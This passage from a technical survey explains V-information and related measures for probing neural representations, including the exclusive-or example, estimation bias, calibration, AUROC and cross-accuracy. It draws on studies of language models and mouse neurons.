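The same restriction is possible for log loss. Xu and colleagues start from a family V of forecasters. Each forecaster f takes a value x and returns a distribution f[x] over the values of Y. It also returns a distribution f[∅] when it has no input. The *V-entropy* is the lowest expected log loss in the family, with or without X, and *V-information* is the difference:

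H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](Y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible forecaster, these are the conditional entropy, the entropy and the mutual information.

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance makes the best forecast without X available to someone who has X as well.

V-information is zero when X and Y are independent. The expected loss of a forecaster f is then the average, over the values x, of the expected loss from always issuing the forecast f[x]. Each of these forecasts is available without X, so none has an expected loss below H_V(Y), and their average can't be below it either.

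V-information does not obey the data processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues use encryption to show why. Suppose X is a message encrypted with RSA, whose public key is known, and Y is the message's topic. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text, so encryption does not change the mutual information with the topic. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing functions, the V-information is close to zero until someone decrypts the message. V does not include decryption followed by language processing, so the condition on composites fails.

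They argue that the data processing inequality suits the study of communication but not machine learning, where people compute features to make a target easier to predict. This is right when the question is what a particular reader can do, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep a secret from all readers. In another experiment, they trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks. On three standard datasets, this worked against that family but failed against other families.

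Researchers can also use V-information to compare readers of the same text. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They measured how well a fine-tuned language model could predict from a listing whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the V-information rose by 0.143 bits, more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase. In a study with people, they found little or no change in the information humans could use.

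*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also assumes a reader with limited computing power. It distinguishes between structure that the reader can learn from data and content that merely looks random to the reader, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

V-information can exceed mutual information if the family V has a poor baseline. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.8 and X is a copy of Y. Let V contain a forecaster that is certain Y equals X, along with constant forecasts of 0 percent, 50 percent and 100 percent. Without X, the best constant forecast is 50 percent, with a loss of 1 bit. With X, the loss is zero. The V-information is 1 bit, even though the mutual information, which here equals the entropy of Y, is 0.722 bits. Dubois and colleagues use H(Y) in place of H_V(Y), which prevents this. The two definitions agree whenever the family includes a constant forecast of the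 true base rates.

Where they agree, V-information has a simple relationship to mutual information. The expected log loss of a forecaster exceeds H(Y|X) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities p(y|x) and the forecasts f[x]. The smallest excess in the family is what *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls the *V-entropy gap*, and

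I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − gap.

A layer can never raise the mutual information, but it can reduce the gap between mutual information and V-information. V-information rises if this gap shrinks by more than the mutual information falls.

The R² of linear regression is also a form of V-information. Suppose Y is a number, and each forecast is a normal distribution with variance 1/2 and a mean equal to a weighted sum of the activations plus an intercept. The log loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant. V-information is therefore the reduction in mean squared error, which is R² times the variance of Y.

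If the variance of the family's forecasts is also fitted, V-information becomes −½ log(1 − R²), a special case of a formula that Ghorbani proves. Glaser and colleagues decoded a rat's position with an R² of 0.35 using a linear filter and 0.62 using a recurrent network, which would correspond to 0.31 and 0.70 bits for a single coordinate.

Ghorbani's full formula gives *conditional V-information*, H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,X), where B is a representation the forecaster already has. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this quantity to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. In the motion study, B was the model's estimate and X was the layer.

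### Reading an exclusive-or

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. The representation X = (A, B) determines Y, so the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. The four equally likely values of X are the corners of a square, with Y = 1 at one pair of opposite corners and Y = 0 at the other pair.

The rule "answer 1 if A + B is at least 1" is wrong only at (1, 1), so its accuracy is 0.75. No linear rule does better. Write s(a, b) for a rule's weighted sum plus intercept, with positive values meaning "1". For every choice of weights,

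s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).

A perfect rule would need the left side to be positive and the right side to be zero or negative, which is impossible.

Now consider logistic forecasts, which turn the same kind of score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), that Y = 1. If Y is 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and if Y is 0, it is log(1 + e^s). Write L(u) = log(1 + e^u). The average loss over the four corners is

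¼ [L(−s(0,1)) + L(−s(1,0)) + L(s(0,0)) + L(s(1,1))].

L curves upwards, so this average is at least the value of L at the average of the four arguments. The arguments add up to zero by the equation above, and L(0) is 1 bit, so no logistic forecast has an expected loss below 1 bit. The only one that reaches 1 bit has a score of zero, and so a forecast of 50 percent, at every corner. The loss without X is also 1 bit, so the logistic V-information is zero.

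For example, a forecaster with scores of −1, 1, 1 and 3 at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) favours the right answer at the first three corners, with a loss of 0.45 bits at each. At (1,1) it strongly favours the wrong answer, with a loss of 4.40 bits, so its average loss is 1.44 bits. Dividing every score by ten lowers the average to 1.005 bits, which is still worse than the uninformed forecast.

With unrestricted decoders, accuracy can exceed the base rate only if the mutual information is positive, though positive mutual information doesn't guarantee a gain. With linear decoders, accuracy can exceed the base rate even when the V-information is zero. In this example, the best linear accuracy is 0.25 above the base rate, but the logistic V-information is zero.

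The example also shows how a fitted probe can differ from the best decoder. Given plenty of data, a logistic regression will have weights close to zero, and sampling noise will determine its answer at each corner. Its accuracy could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

Suppose a later layer keeps A and B and includes their product, AB, as a third feature. The exclusive-or of A and B equals A + B − 2AB, so a linear rule on the three features has an accuracy of 1. A logistic forecaster can bring its loss as close to zero as we like by multiplying this rule's score by a large enough number, so the V-information is 1 bit. The table uses a report of a fair coin toss, as in earlier examples, but this report is right only 70 percent of the time.

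| Representation | Mutual information (bits) | Best linear accuracy | Logistic V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A, B and AB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report that is right 70 percent of the time | 0.119 | 0.70 | 0.119 |

The pair of bits beats the report by mutual information and by linear accuracy but loses by logistic V-information.

This is a serious problem for the common practice of interpreting a probe's performance as an estimate of mutual information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, fits logistic regressions to the activations at each layer and treats their performance "as an approximation to the mutual information" with the label. For the exclusive-or, an estimate based on a logistic probe's log loss would be zero, although the mutual information is as high as possible.

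*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains a separate linear probe at each layer of a language model to read the carries and result digits of an addition. It treats test accuracy at or near 100 percent as a sign that the layer has formed a clear and stable representation. The digits in the prompt already determine the carries and the result, so the probes locate the layer at which a linear decoder can read them.

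Linear probes also miss some targets completely in other data. Earlier research on the video model Wan 2.1 found that a linear probe on the model's compressed version of each video did no better than chance at identifying physically implausible videos. Ghorbani computed one fixed nonlinear feature from that compressed version, the size of local changes between frames. A linear readout of this feature picked the plausible video from a pair 78 percent of the time.

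### Bounds between error and V-entropy

A low V-entropy guarantees a high accuracy. Any forecaster can act as a decoder by naming the value it considers most probable. Each of its errors adds at least 1 bit of log loss, as in Choi and colleagues' bound, so its error rate is no more than the average log loss in bits. Taking the lowest loss in the family gives

1 − Acc_F(X;Y) ≤ H_V(Y|X)

for any decoder class F that contains these decoders.

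If V-entropy is 0.1 bits, the best accuracy is at least 0.9. Machine-learning software usually reports log loss in nats, and a loss of 0.1 nats is 0.144 bits, which guarantees an accuracy of only 0.856. For a binary target, a V-entropy of 1 bit guarantees nothing about accuracy, although the best linear decoder for the exclusive-or has an error of 0.25.

Hellman and Raviv's bound, which is twice as strong, does not hold for restricted families. The imperfect probe described earlier has an error rate of 0.2 and a loss of only about 0.2 bits, which violates the bound, and a family might contain no better decoder.

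Fano's upper limit on H(Y|X) holds whatever the family, but it applies to V-entropy only if V contains a suitable forecaster. Suppose a decoder f in F has an error rate of e, and V contains the forecaster that gives a probability of 1 − e to f(x) and e/(k − 1) to each of the other values. This forecaster's loss is −log(1 − e) when f is right and −log[e/(k − 1)] when f is wrong, so its expected loss is

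−(1 − e) log(1 − e) − e log[e/(k − 1)] = h(e) + e log(k − 1).

This is exactly Fano's bound, so V-entropy cannot be higher.

Logistic forecasts for the exclusive-or violate the bound. The best linear rule has an error of 0.25, so Fano's limit is h(0.25) = 0.811 bits, but the V-entropy is 1 bit. To reach 0.811, a forecaster would have to give the linear rule's guess a probability of 0.75 at every corner. A logistic forecaster can do this at three corners, with scores of −1.10, 1.10 and 1.10, but the equation for s then forces a score of 3.30 at (1,1). There it gives the wrong answer a probability of 27/28, which raises its average loss to 1.51 bits. Logistic forecasts always become more confident further from the boundary, and the linear rule is wrong at the corner furthest from it.

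A different way of assigning probabilities to the same linear rules removes the problem:

| Forecasts of the exclusive-or | V-entropy (bits) | V-information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0 |
| Linear rule, one probability for all its guesses | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Linear rule, separate probabilities for "0" and "1" | 0.689 | 0.311 |
| Any function | 0 | 1 |

The best accuracy is 0.75 in each of the first three rows because all three families allow the same decision boundaries. So logistic V-information can be zero even when linear decoders are useful, as may happen when their errors occur where logistic forecasts are most confident.

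Allowing one probability for all guesses also changes the comparison with the report that is right 70 percent of the time. The report still has 0.119 bits of V-information, but the pair of bits now has 0.189 and ranks higher, as it does by accuracy. When linear decoders of a balanced binary target make forecasts of this form, the two measures always rank representations the same way, because V-information is then 1 − h(e), where e is the lowest error rate the decoders can achieve.

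## Estimating the measures from a finite sample

Every measure so far depends on the true joint probabilities of the representation and the target, but an experimenter has only a sample. Three different numbers can then pass for "the accuracy":

- The best accuracy in the decoder class, Acc_F.
- The true accuracy of the one decoder that training produced.
- The held-out score, which is the fraction of cases that this decoder gets right in a sample kept out of training.

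### Held-out scores and training scores

If the held-out cases are independent draws from the same population, the held-out score equals the decoder's true accuracy on average, so it estimates a lower bound on Acc_F.

The best training score errs the other way. Any fixed decoder f has an expected training score equal to its true accuracy. The decoder that fits the training sample best scores at least as well as f on that sample. This is true for every f in the class, so

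E[held-out score] ≤ Acc_F ≤ E[best training score].

Choosing the better of even two decoders inflates the training score. If the target is a fair coin and the class contains only "always heads" and "always tails", the better of the two has an average training score of 0.62 on ten tosses and 0.54 on a hundred, although both have an expected accuracy of 0.5 on new tosses. The inflation can be much larger with richer classes. A linear classifier with an intercept can fit almost any labels when there are at least as many activations as training cases, so a perfect training score is then no evidence that the activations contain information about the target.

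*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports how often probes of language models did well on training cases but poorly on test cases. Of 1,272 probes, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten for at least 95 percent of training cases. Of those 591, 165 did so for at least half of the test cases, and the other 426 did so for fewer than a tenth.

The bias returns when researchers use held-out scores to make a choice, such as which layer to report. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks in a model's activations for signs that its answer is correct, chooses the layer with the highest score and reports that same score. If none of 32 layers helped to predict a balanced binary target, and their accuracies on 200 test cases were independent, the highest accuracy would average about 0.57. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so the real bias is smaller. Using a further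 sample only for the final score removes the bias.

### Training on log loss can miss the most accurate decoder

Fitting software rarely searches for the decoder with the fewest mistakes. For linear classifiers that search is NP-hard in general, as Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, point out, so in practice people minimise a convex loss such as log loss instead. The paper constructs a case in which this goes badly wrong. Here it is with numbers, for a single activation and a binary target:

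| Activation | Target | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 5% |
| −0.05 | 0 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% |

The rule "answer 1 if the activation is positive" is right 90 percent of the time. But logistic regression gives the activation a weight of −1.20, which reverses the rule, so it is right only 10 percent of the time. This weight gives a log loss of 0.978 bits, while every positive weight gives a loss above 1 bit. Most activations are so small that a moderate weight barely moves their forecasts from 50:50, so the few large activations determine the sign of the weight.

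More data would not help, because these are the true probabilities. Anyone would notice an accuracy of 0.10 on a balanced target, but a milder version of the same failure could reduce a best accuracy of 0.90 to 0.75 and go unnoticed, because 0.75 still looks respectable.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a guarantee for hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1, and some linear rule classifies all but a fraction ν of cases correctly, with a margin of at least M. Minimising hinge loss, with a limit on the size of the weights that depends on M, then gives an error of at most (1/M + 1)ν. With M = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 0.11. No convex loss has a guarantee better than about half this bound. For squared error, which Li and Subramani used for their linear probes, the worst-case error grows with 1/M² instead of 1/M.

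An easy precaution is to fit several decoders from the same class. Chen and colleagues fit three kinds of linear classifier to their mouse data: a Poisson decoder, logistic regression and a support vector machine. The true accuracy of each is a lower bound on the same Acc_F, so the highest of the three is the tightest bound, provided that it is chosen using separate data.

### Sampling error

For a fixed decoder with true accuracy a, the standard error of the score on n independent cases is

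√[a(1 − a)/n].

For an accuracy of 0.8 measured on 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.013, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.025 to each side. With 100 cases, it extends about 0.08.

Log loss is usually noisier than accuracy. If a report of a coin toss is right 80 percent of the time, its log loss is 0.322 bits when it is right and 2.322 bits when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 0.8 bits. After 1,000 tosses, the accuracy gain of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.013 and the mutual information of 0.278 bits has a standard error of 0.025 bits, so the mutual information is about twice as uncertain relative to its size.

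Comparing two probes on the same cases is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose probes with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82 are tested on the same 1,000 cases, with only the second right on 4 percent of them and only the first right on 2 percent. The difference of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.008. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.018, too large to distinguish the difference from chance. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) uses a paired method that resamples the test cases 2,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. Its intervals treat the fitted probes as fixed, so they leave out how much the scores would vary if the probes were retrained on new data.

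The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but recordings of successive moments usually are not. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) includes a correct and an incorrect version of each medical fact, so it resamples whole facts, keeping the two versions together. Cross-validation, which places each case in the test set in turn, creates further dependence because the fitted decoders share training data. *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (2026) shows that conventional intervals can be too narrow when researchers compare fitted models this way, and derives wider ones from the correlation between the folds.

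### Uninformative features

Adding a feature to a representation cannot lower the best achievable accuracy if decoders are allowed to ignore the feature. It can still lower the accuracy of a fitted decoder. In a finite sample, every useless feature has some chance correlation with the target, and training gives the feature a weight based on that correlation.

For a balanced binary target, let one feature be normally distributed with variance 1 around +0.84 or −0.84, depending on the target. Its best accuracy is 0.80. Now add features of pure noise, also with variance 1, and fit the decoder used in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, which weights each feature by the difference between its averages for the two target values. Each noise feature gets a weight of random sign that shrinks only with the square root of the number of training cases. With at least a hundred or so training cases, the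 true accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of noise features to cases:

| Noise features per training case | Best accuracy | Accuracy of the fitted decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When a layer with 4,000 activations scores lower than one with 500, the cause may be the larger number of activations. Penalising large weights reduces the problem but seldom eliminates it.

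*Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) reviews Hirotugu Akaike's simple approximation for log loss. If the model is correctly specified and the sample is large, the total log-likelihood on the training data is too optimistic by about p, the number of fitted parameters, or p/n nats per case for n training cases. Half of this is because the training loss is below the lowest achievable loss, and half is because the fitted model's true loss is above it. With 1,000 training cases, adding 100 useless features therefore lowers the training loss by about 0.07 bits per case and raises the held-out loss by the same amount.

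### The guarantee for V-information

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error of V-information. It applies to the *empirical V-information*, which takes the lowest average log loss with and without X on a single sample, so the same N cases serve for fitting and scoring. If every log-probability that the family can issue is between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the empirical V-information is within

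4R_N + 2B √[2 ln(1/δ)/N]

of the true one, in nats. R_N is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs attached to the cases. It is larger for more flexible families and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

With B = 5, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.24 nats. The V-information about a binary target is at most 0.69 nats if the baseline is the true base rate. The guarantee, which holds with probability 0.90, therefore allows an error of about a third of that maximum, even before adding the complexity term. Reducing the second term to 0.01 nats would take about six million cases. Setting B = 5 also excludes any forecaster that can give an outcome a probability below 0.0067, such as a logistic regression with unlimited weights.

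Xu and colleagues also work out the complete bound for linear regression with limited weights. If inputs and outputs have length at most 1, the bound is 0.31 nats for the same N and δ, while the V-information can be at most 0.5 nats.

These bounds are loose because they must hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions. In one of the paper's simulations, V-information with Gaussian forecasts needed only about 100 samples to correctly identify which of several ten-dimensional variables were directly connected. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the error goes to zero at a rate that depends on the family's complexity, whereas no such general guarantee exists for mutual information. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) note that provably no estimator of mutual information is good for all finite data sets.

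Many researchers score the forecaster on held-out data instead, as Frey and Ethayarajh did with Etsy listings. They acknowledge that training a large language model is not guaranteed to find the best forecaster in the family. A poor forecaster with X makes the estimate too low, but a poor baseline makes it too high, so the estimate is a lower bound only if the baseline is right. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes vision-language models on 191 multiple-choice questions whose four answers are not equally common. It uses the entropy of those answers, 1.267 nats, as its baseline and notes that assuming equal frequencies would have inflated every estimate by 0.119 nats. For its probe accuracies, however, it reports a chance level of 25 percent, though always giving the most common answer would be right 37 percent of the time.

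### Correcting the upward bias

Empirical V-information, like the best training score, tends to be too high because the decoder is fitted and scored on the same sample. By Akaike's approximation, a useless representation decoded with p fitted weights appears to have p/(2n) nats of information, where n is the sample size.

Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, show that the bias matters even for small neural networks and propose subtracting it. They calculate the empirical V-information for the real data and subtract the value for data in which X and Y are independent, which one can make by shuffling the labels. The difference is the *VI-Growth*. If the representation is useless, both terms have the same distribution, so the difference is zero on average.

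The subtraction can overcorrect. A family flexible enough to fit any labels reaches a training loss of zero on both the real and the shuffled data, so its VI-Growth is zero even if X determines Y. Ghosh and Motani therefore calculate the VI-Growth for each of a sequence of increasingly complex families and take the largest value. They call this *ordered VI-Growth*, or O-VIG, and prove that it is a tighter lower bound on the true V-information than the empirical value. In their experiments, O-VIG reduced the bias and consistently did better than the leading alternatives at estimating mutual information and the complexity of data sets. Some upward bias must remain for useless representations, because the largest of several noisy estimates is above zero on average even when each has a mean of zero.

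Estimates of mutual information from tables of counts have a similar bias. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the conditional entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average, and that this average never falls as the sample grows. Conditional entropy is a concave function of the joint distribution, and the observed frequencies average to the true probabilities, so the average estimate cannot exceed the true value. In the extreme case, each value of X occurs only once, so X appears to determine Y and the estimated mutual information equals the estimated entropy of Y.

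Repeating the analysis does not reveal this bias. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimated information by dividing a network's activity into cells and counting the samples in each cell. When the samples were concentrated in few cells, the estimates varied by 0.148 bits between training runs, and the Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for bias, changed them by 0.114 bits. When the samples were spread thinly, the estimates were less accurate even though they varied by only 0.025 bits between runs. The correction grew to 3.7 bits on average, and some corrected estimates were as low as −3.2 bits.

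The data processing inequality can be used to check the estimates. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) reports that the estimated information about the target rose from the first layer to the fifth, which is impossible for complete layers. The rise shrank with more data, so the paper rightly attributes it to the estimator. The paper also subtracts an estimate made with shuffled labels, but warns that this does not guarantee an unbiased result.

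### Confident errors and calibration

Another weakness of held-out log loss is that a few cases can dominate it. If a probe gives the true answer a probability of 0.001 in 1 percent of cases, those cases add 0.01 × 9.97 ≈ 0.1 bits to the average, a tenth of the entropy of a fair binary target, but lower the accuracy by at most 0.01. They also make the estimate unstable, since a test set of 1,000 will contain about 10 such cases, give or take 3, and each one changes the average by about 0.01 bits.

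Often a probe separates the target values well, but its predicted probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains how log loss splits into two parts that distinguish poor separation from poorly calibrated probabilities. The *refinement error* is the entropy of Y that remains once the forecast is known, H(Y|f(X)). The *calibration error* is the average KL divergence between the true frequencies of Y given each forecast and the forecast itself. It is zero when the two match, so that, for example, the target is 1 in 70 percent of the cases where the probe forecasts a 70 percent chance of 1.

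Consider a probe for a fair binary target that always gives its guess a probability of 0.99 and is right 80 percent of the time. Like the overconfident coin forecast earlier, it has a log loss of 1.340 bits, of which 0.618 bits are calibration error. The estimated information is −0.34 bits, but replacing 0.99 with 0.80, the probe's actual accuracy, raises the estimate to 0.278 bits.

The usual remedy is *temperature scaling*, which multiplies all the log-probabilities by one number, β, and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. Here β = 0.30 turns 99 percent into 80 percent. The experimenter chooses β on data kept out of both training and final scoring. Scaling doesn't change which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. A rescaled logistic forecast is still a logistic forecast, so the held-out gain over the base rates remains an estimate of a lower bound on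 logistic V-information. More flexible methods such as isotonic regression, which can apply any increasing function, may produce forecasts outside the logistic family, and the exclusive-or example showed how much that can change the result.

Calibration also affects when to stop training. Berta and colleagues tracked both errors while a neural network learned to classify images and found that they were lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimized neither. They recommend stopping when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest.

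Rankings of models by calibration mean little unless the probing procedure is fixed. *PRISM* (2026) compares models that turn microscope images of tissue into representations. With linear probes on one data set, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.213 to 0.313 for one model as the number of labelled images rose. With a small neural network as the probe, the gap shrank from 0.144 to 0.086. The type of probe and the number of labelled images hardly affected comparisons of how well the probes distinguished the classes.

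### Accuracy, AUROC and log loss

Recent work on probes often reports the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as its main result instead of accuracy or log loss. Wang and colleagues used it for their grammaticality probes. The AUROC is the probability that a random case with Y = 1 scores higher than a random case with Y = 0. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and doesn't measure calibration.

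*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which the three measures differ. The target Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2. The model always answers "0" because the score for "1" is always lower, but Z can be recovered exactly from that score. The table compares this case with the overconfident probe and with the noisy and intermittent reports of a coin toss.

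| Forecasts | Accuracy | AUROC | Log loss (bits) | Log loss after recalibration (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy report, stated as 80 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| The same, stated as 99 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.340 | 0.722 |
| Intermittent report | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Scores 0 and Z − 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.039 | 0 |

The last column allows any increasing function of the forecast. Temperature scaling alone could not correct the last row, because it never moves a forecast across 50 percent. Moving the decoder's threshold would correct it, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* accordingly reports accuracy at both a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and a tuned one.

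AUROC and the recalibrated log loss put the four rows in the same order, including the two reports that accuracy ranks the other way. The two orders need not match in general, but the match here makes AUROC a useful second measure when a researcher suspects that accuracy does not reflect differences in confidence.

AUROC is also unaffected by the base rate. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect faulty tool calls by language models, prefers it for this reason when comparing models with different error rates. However, AUROC can hide a low share of correct flags when errors are rare. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, the share of wrong answers ranged from 6.2 to 71.5 percent. A probe that flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones would have the same point on the ROC curve at both extremes, but 95 percent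 of its flags would be correct at the higher error rate and only 35 percent at the lower. The paper therefore adds average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds and has a chance level equal to the error rate.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that, for a calibrated probe, AUROC is equivalent to accuracy averaged over many possible base rates, with weights determined by the probe's own scores. Two probes with the same AUROC may therefore perform well at different base rates, and those base rates may be unlike the one a user faces.

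*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports AUROC for the ordering of cases, separate diagnostics for calibration, and the Brier score and log loss, which reflect both. Together these are more informative than log loss alone, because a fall in log loss could come from better ordering or from a better scale, and only better ordering indicates that the probe has extracted more information from the representation.

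## Cross-accuracy and cross-entropy when a decoder meets new data

A held-out score estimates how well a decoder will do on new cases from the population that supplied its training data. Researchers often want to know how well it will do on a different population. For example, a decoder trained to read an animal's location from its neurons during a task may not work when the animal wanders freely. If it fails, the neurons may encode location differently in the two conditions, but the failure could have other causes.

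### Cross-accuracy and decoding divergence

Call the conditions A and B, and let f_A be the decoder in F with the highest accuracy in A. Chen and colleagues define the *cross-accuracy* from A to B as the accuracy of f_A on data from B:

XAcc(A→B) = Pr[f_A(X′) = Y′],

where X′ and Y′ are the representation and the target in B. The *decoding divergence* is the accuracy lost by using f_A in B instead of the best decoder for B:

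D(B‖A) = Acc(B) − XAcc(A→B).

This is never negative, because f_A belongs to F and Acc(B) is at least the accuracy in B of every decoder in F. The same holds with A and B swapped, so the average of the two directions, the *symmetric decoding divergence*, is never negative either:

SD = ½ [D(B‖A) + D(A‖B)].

D(A‖B) and D(B‖A) can be very different. Suppose the target is a fair coin toss and X is a report of the result that is right 90 percent of the time in A but only 40 percent of the time in B. The best decoder copies the report in A, for an accuracy of 0.9, and reverses it in B, for an accuracy of 0.6. Copying the report in B has an accuracy of 0.4, so D(B‖A) is 0.2. Reversing it in A has an accuracy of 0.1, so D(A‖B) is 0.8, and the average of the two is 0.5.

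Many studies report how far accuracy drops when a decoder moves from A to B. This drop is not the same as the divergence:

Acc(A) − XAcc(A→B) = [Acc(A) − Acc(B)] + D(B‖A).

The bracketed term is how much harder the target is to decode in B than in A, even with the best decoder. In the example, accuracy drops by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, and 0.3 of that drop occurs because the report is less reliable in B. The bracketed term changes sign when the decoder moves from B to A instead, so averaging the drops in both directions cancels it and leaves SD.

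### The parallel with cross-entropy

Chen and colleagues chose these definitions to match Shannon's. Below, p is the distribution that the outcomes follow and q is a forecast.

| Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcomes follow p | Test data come from B |
| The forecast is q | The decoder is the best one for A |
| Cross-entropy, H(p, q) | Cross-accuracy, XAcc(A→B) |
| Entropy, H(p): the lowest cross-entropy for any q | Best accuracy, Acc(B): the highest cross-accuracy for any A |
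| KL divergence, H(p, q) − H(p) | Decoding divergence, Acc(B) − XAcc(A→B) |

They argue that SD detects a change in encoding better than comparing best accuracies does, just as KL divergence is better than comparing entropies. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time has the same entropy as one that lands tails 80 percent of the time, but the KL divergence between them is 1.2 bits. Likewise, if a report is right 90 percent of the time in A and wrong 90 percent of the time in B, the best accuracy is 0.9 in both conditions, but SD is 0.8.

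The table compares a forecast made without X with a decoder that uses X. A fairer comparison would take the forecasts p(y|x) that are correct in A and use them in B. Their average log loss in B minus the conditional entropy in B is the excess log loss, the closest counterpart of the decoding divergence.

### Tied decoders

The cross-accuracy is ambiguous if several decoders tie for best in A. In the earlier example of two independent reports of a coin toss, each wrong with probability 0.2, using either person's report alone gives the best accuracy, 0.80. If the second person guesses at random in B, the cross-accuracy is 0.80 when f_A uses the first person's report and 0.50 when it uses the second's, so D(B‖A) could be 0 or 0.30.

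The correct forecasts in A give 94 percent to the side both people name and 50 percent to each side when they disagree. Their average log loss in B has a single value, 0.944 bits.

Chen and colleagues derive their significance test by assuming that each condition has a unique best decoder. If two decoders tie, chance variation in the training sample determines which one the experimenter gets, and the test statistic follows a mixture of normal distributions instead of a single normal distribution. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test could still work with a larger standard deviation, but they have not proved it.

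Neither measure is well defined if some values of X occur only in B. A decoder's predictions for those values don't affect its accuracy or log loss in A, so fitting the decoder to A constrains them only through the limits of the decoder class.

### Different encodings with the same best decoder

Unlike KL divergence, the decoding divergence can be zero when two encodings differ. Let Y be a fair bit, and let X be a reading of it with an error rate of 0.1 in condition A and 0.3 in condition B. The best decoder in both conditions copies the reading, so both divergences are zero.

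| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the other condition's decoder | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Conditional entropy (bits) | 0.469 | 0.881 |
| Log loss of the other condition's forecasts (bits) | 0.637 | 1.103 |

Forecasts fitted to A give the decoded bit a probability of 90 percent for every reading. In B, their excess log loss is 0.22 bits, and their total loss is higher than the 1 bit from ignoring the reading. The decoder is therefore safe to take from A to B for naming the bit, but not for betting on its probabilities.

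In this example, the difference in best accuracy shows a change that SD misses. SD showed the change when the meaning of the report reversed, but the best accuracies did not, so both measures are worth reporting.

Excess log loss can also miss a change in information. Suppose a report reveals the result of a fair coin toss half the time in condition A and 30 percent of the time in condition B, and is otherwise blank. In both conditions, the correct forecast is certain when the report shows the result and 50:50 when it is blank. A decoder that is optimal for one condition therefore has zero excess log loss in the other, although the information falls from 0.5 bits in A to 0.3 bits in B.

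A positive divergence doesn't always mean that the encoding changed. Suppose a report is right 80 percent of the time in both conditions, whatever the target's value. The target is 0 or 1 equally often in A, but is 1 in 90 percent of cases in B. The best decoder for A copies the report and has an accuracy of 0.8 in B. The best decoder for B always answers 1 and has an accuracy of 0.9, so D(B‖A) is 0.1. Testing for a change in encoding requires the same mix of target values in both conditions.

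### Location in the mouse prefrontal cortex

Chen and colleagues used SD to test whether neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice encode location differently when the mice work for a reward. The maze was T-shaped, with a holding zone at the base and a water spout in each arm. In each trial, the mouse visited the only open arm, returned to the base, and waited there for ten seconds. It then had to enter the opposite arm to get water. Later in the same session, the mouse explored the maze freely while the experimenters recorded the same neurons. The study used eight mice and 12 sessions, with 38 to 104 neurons per session.

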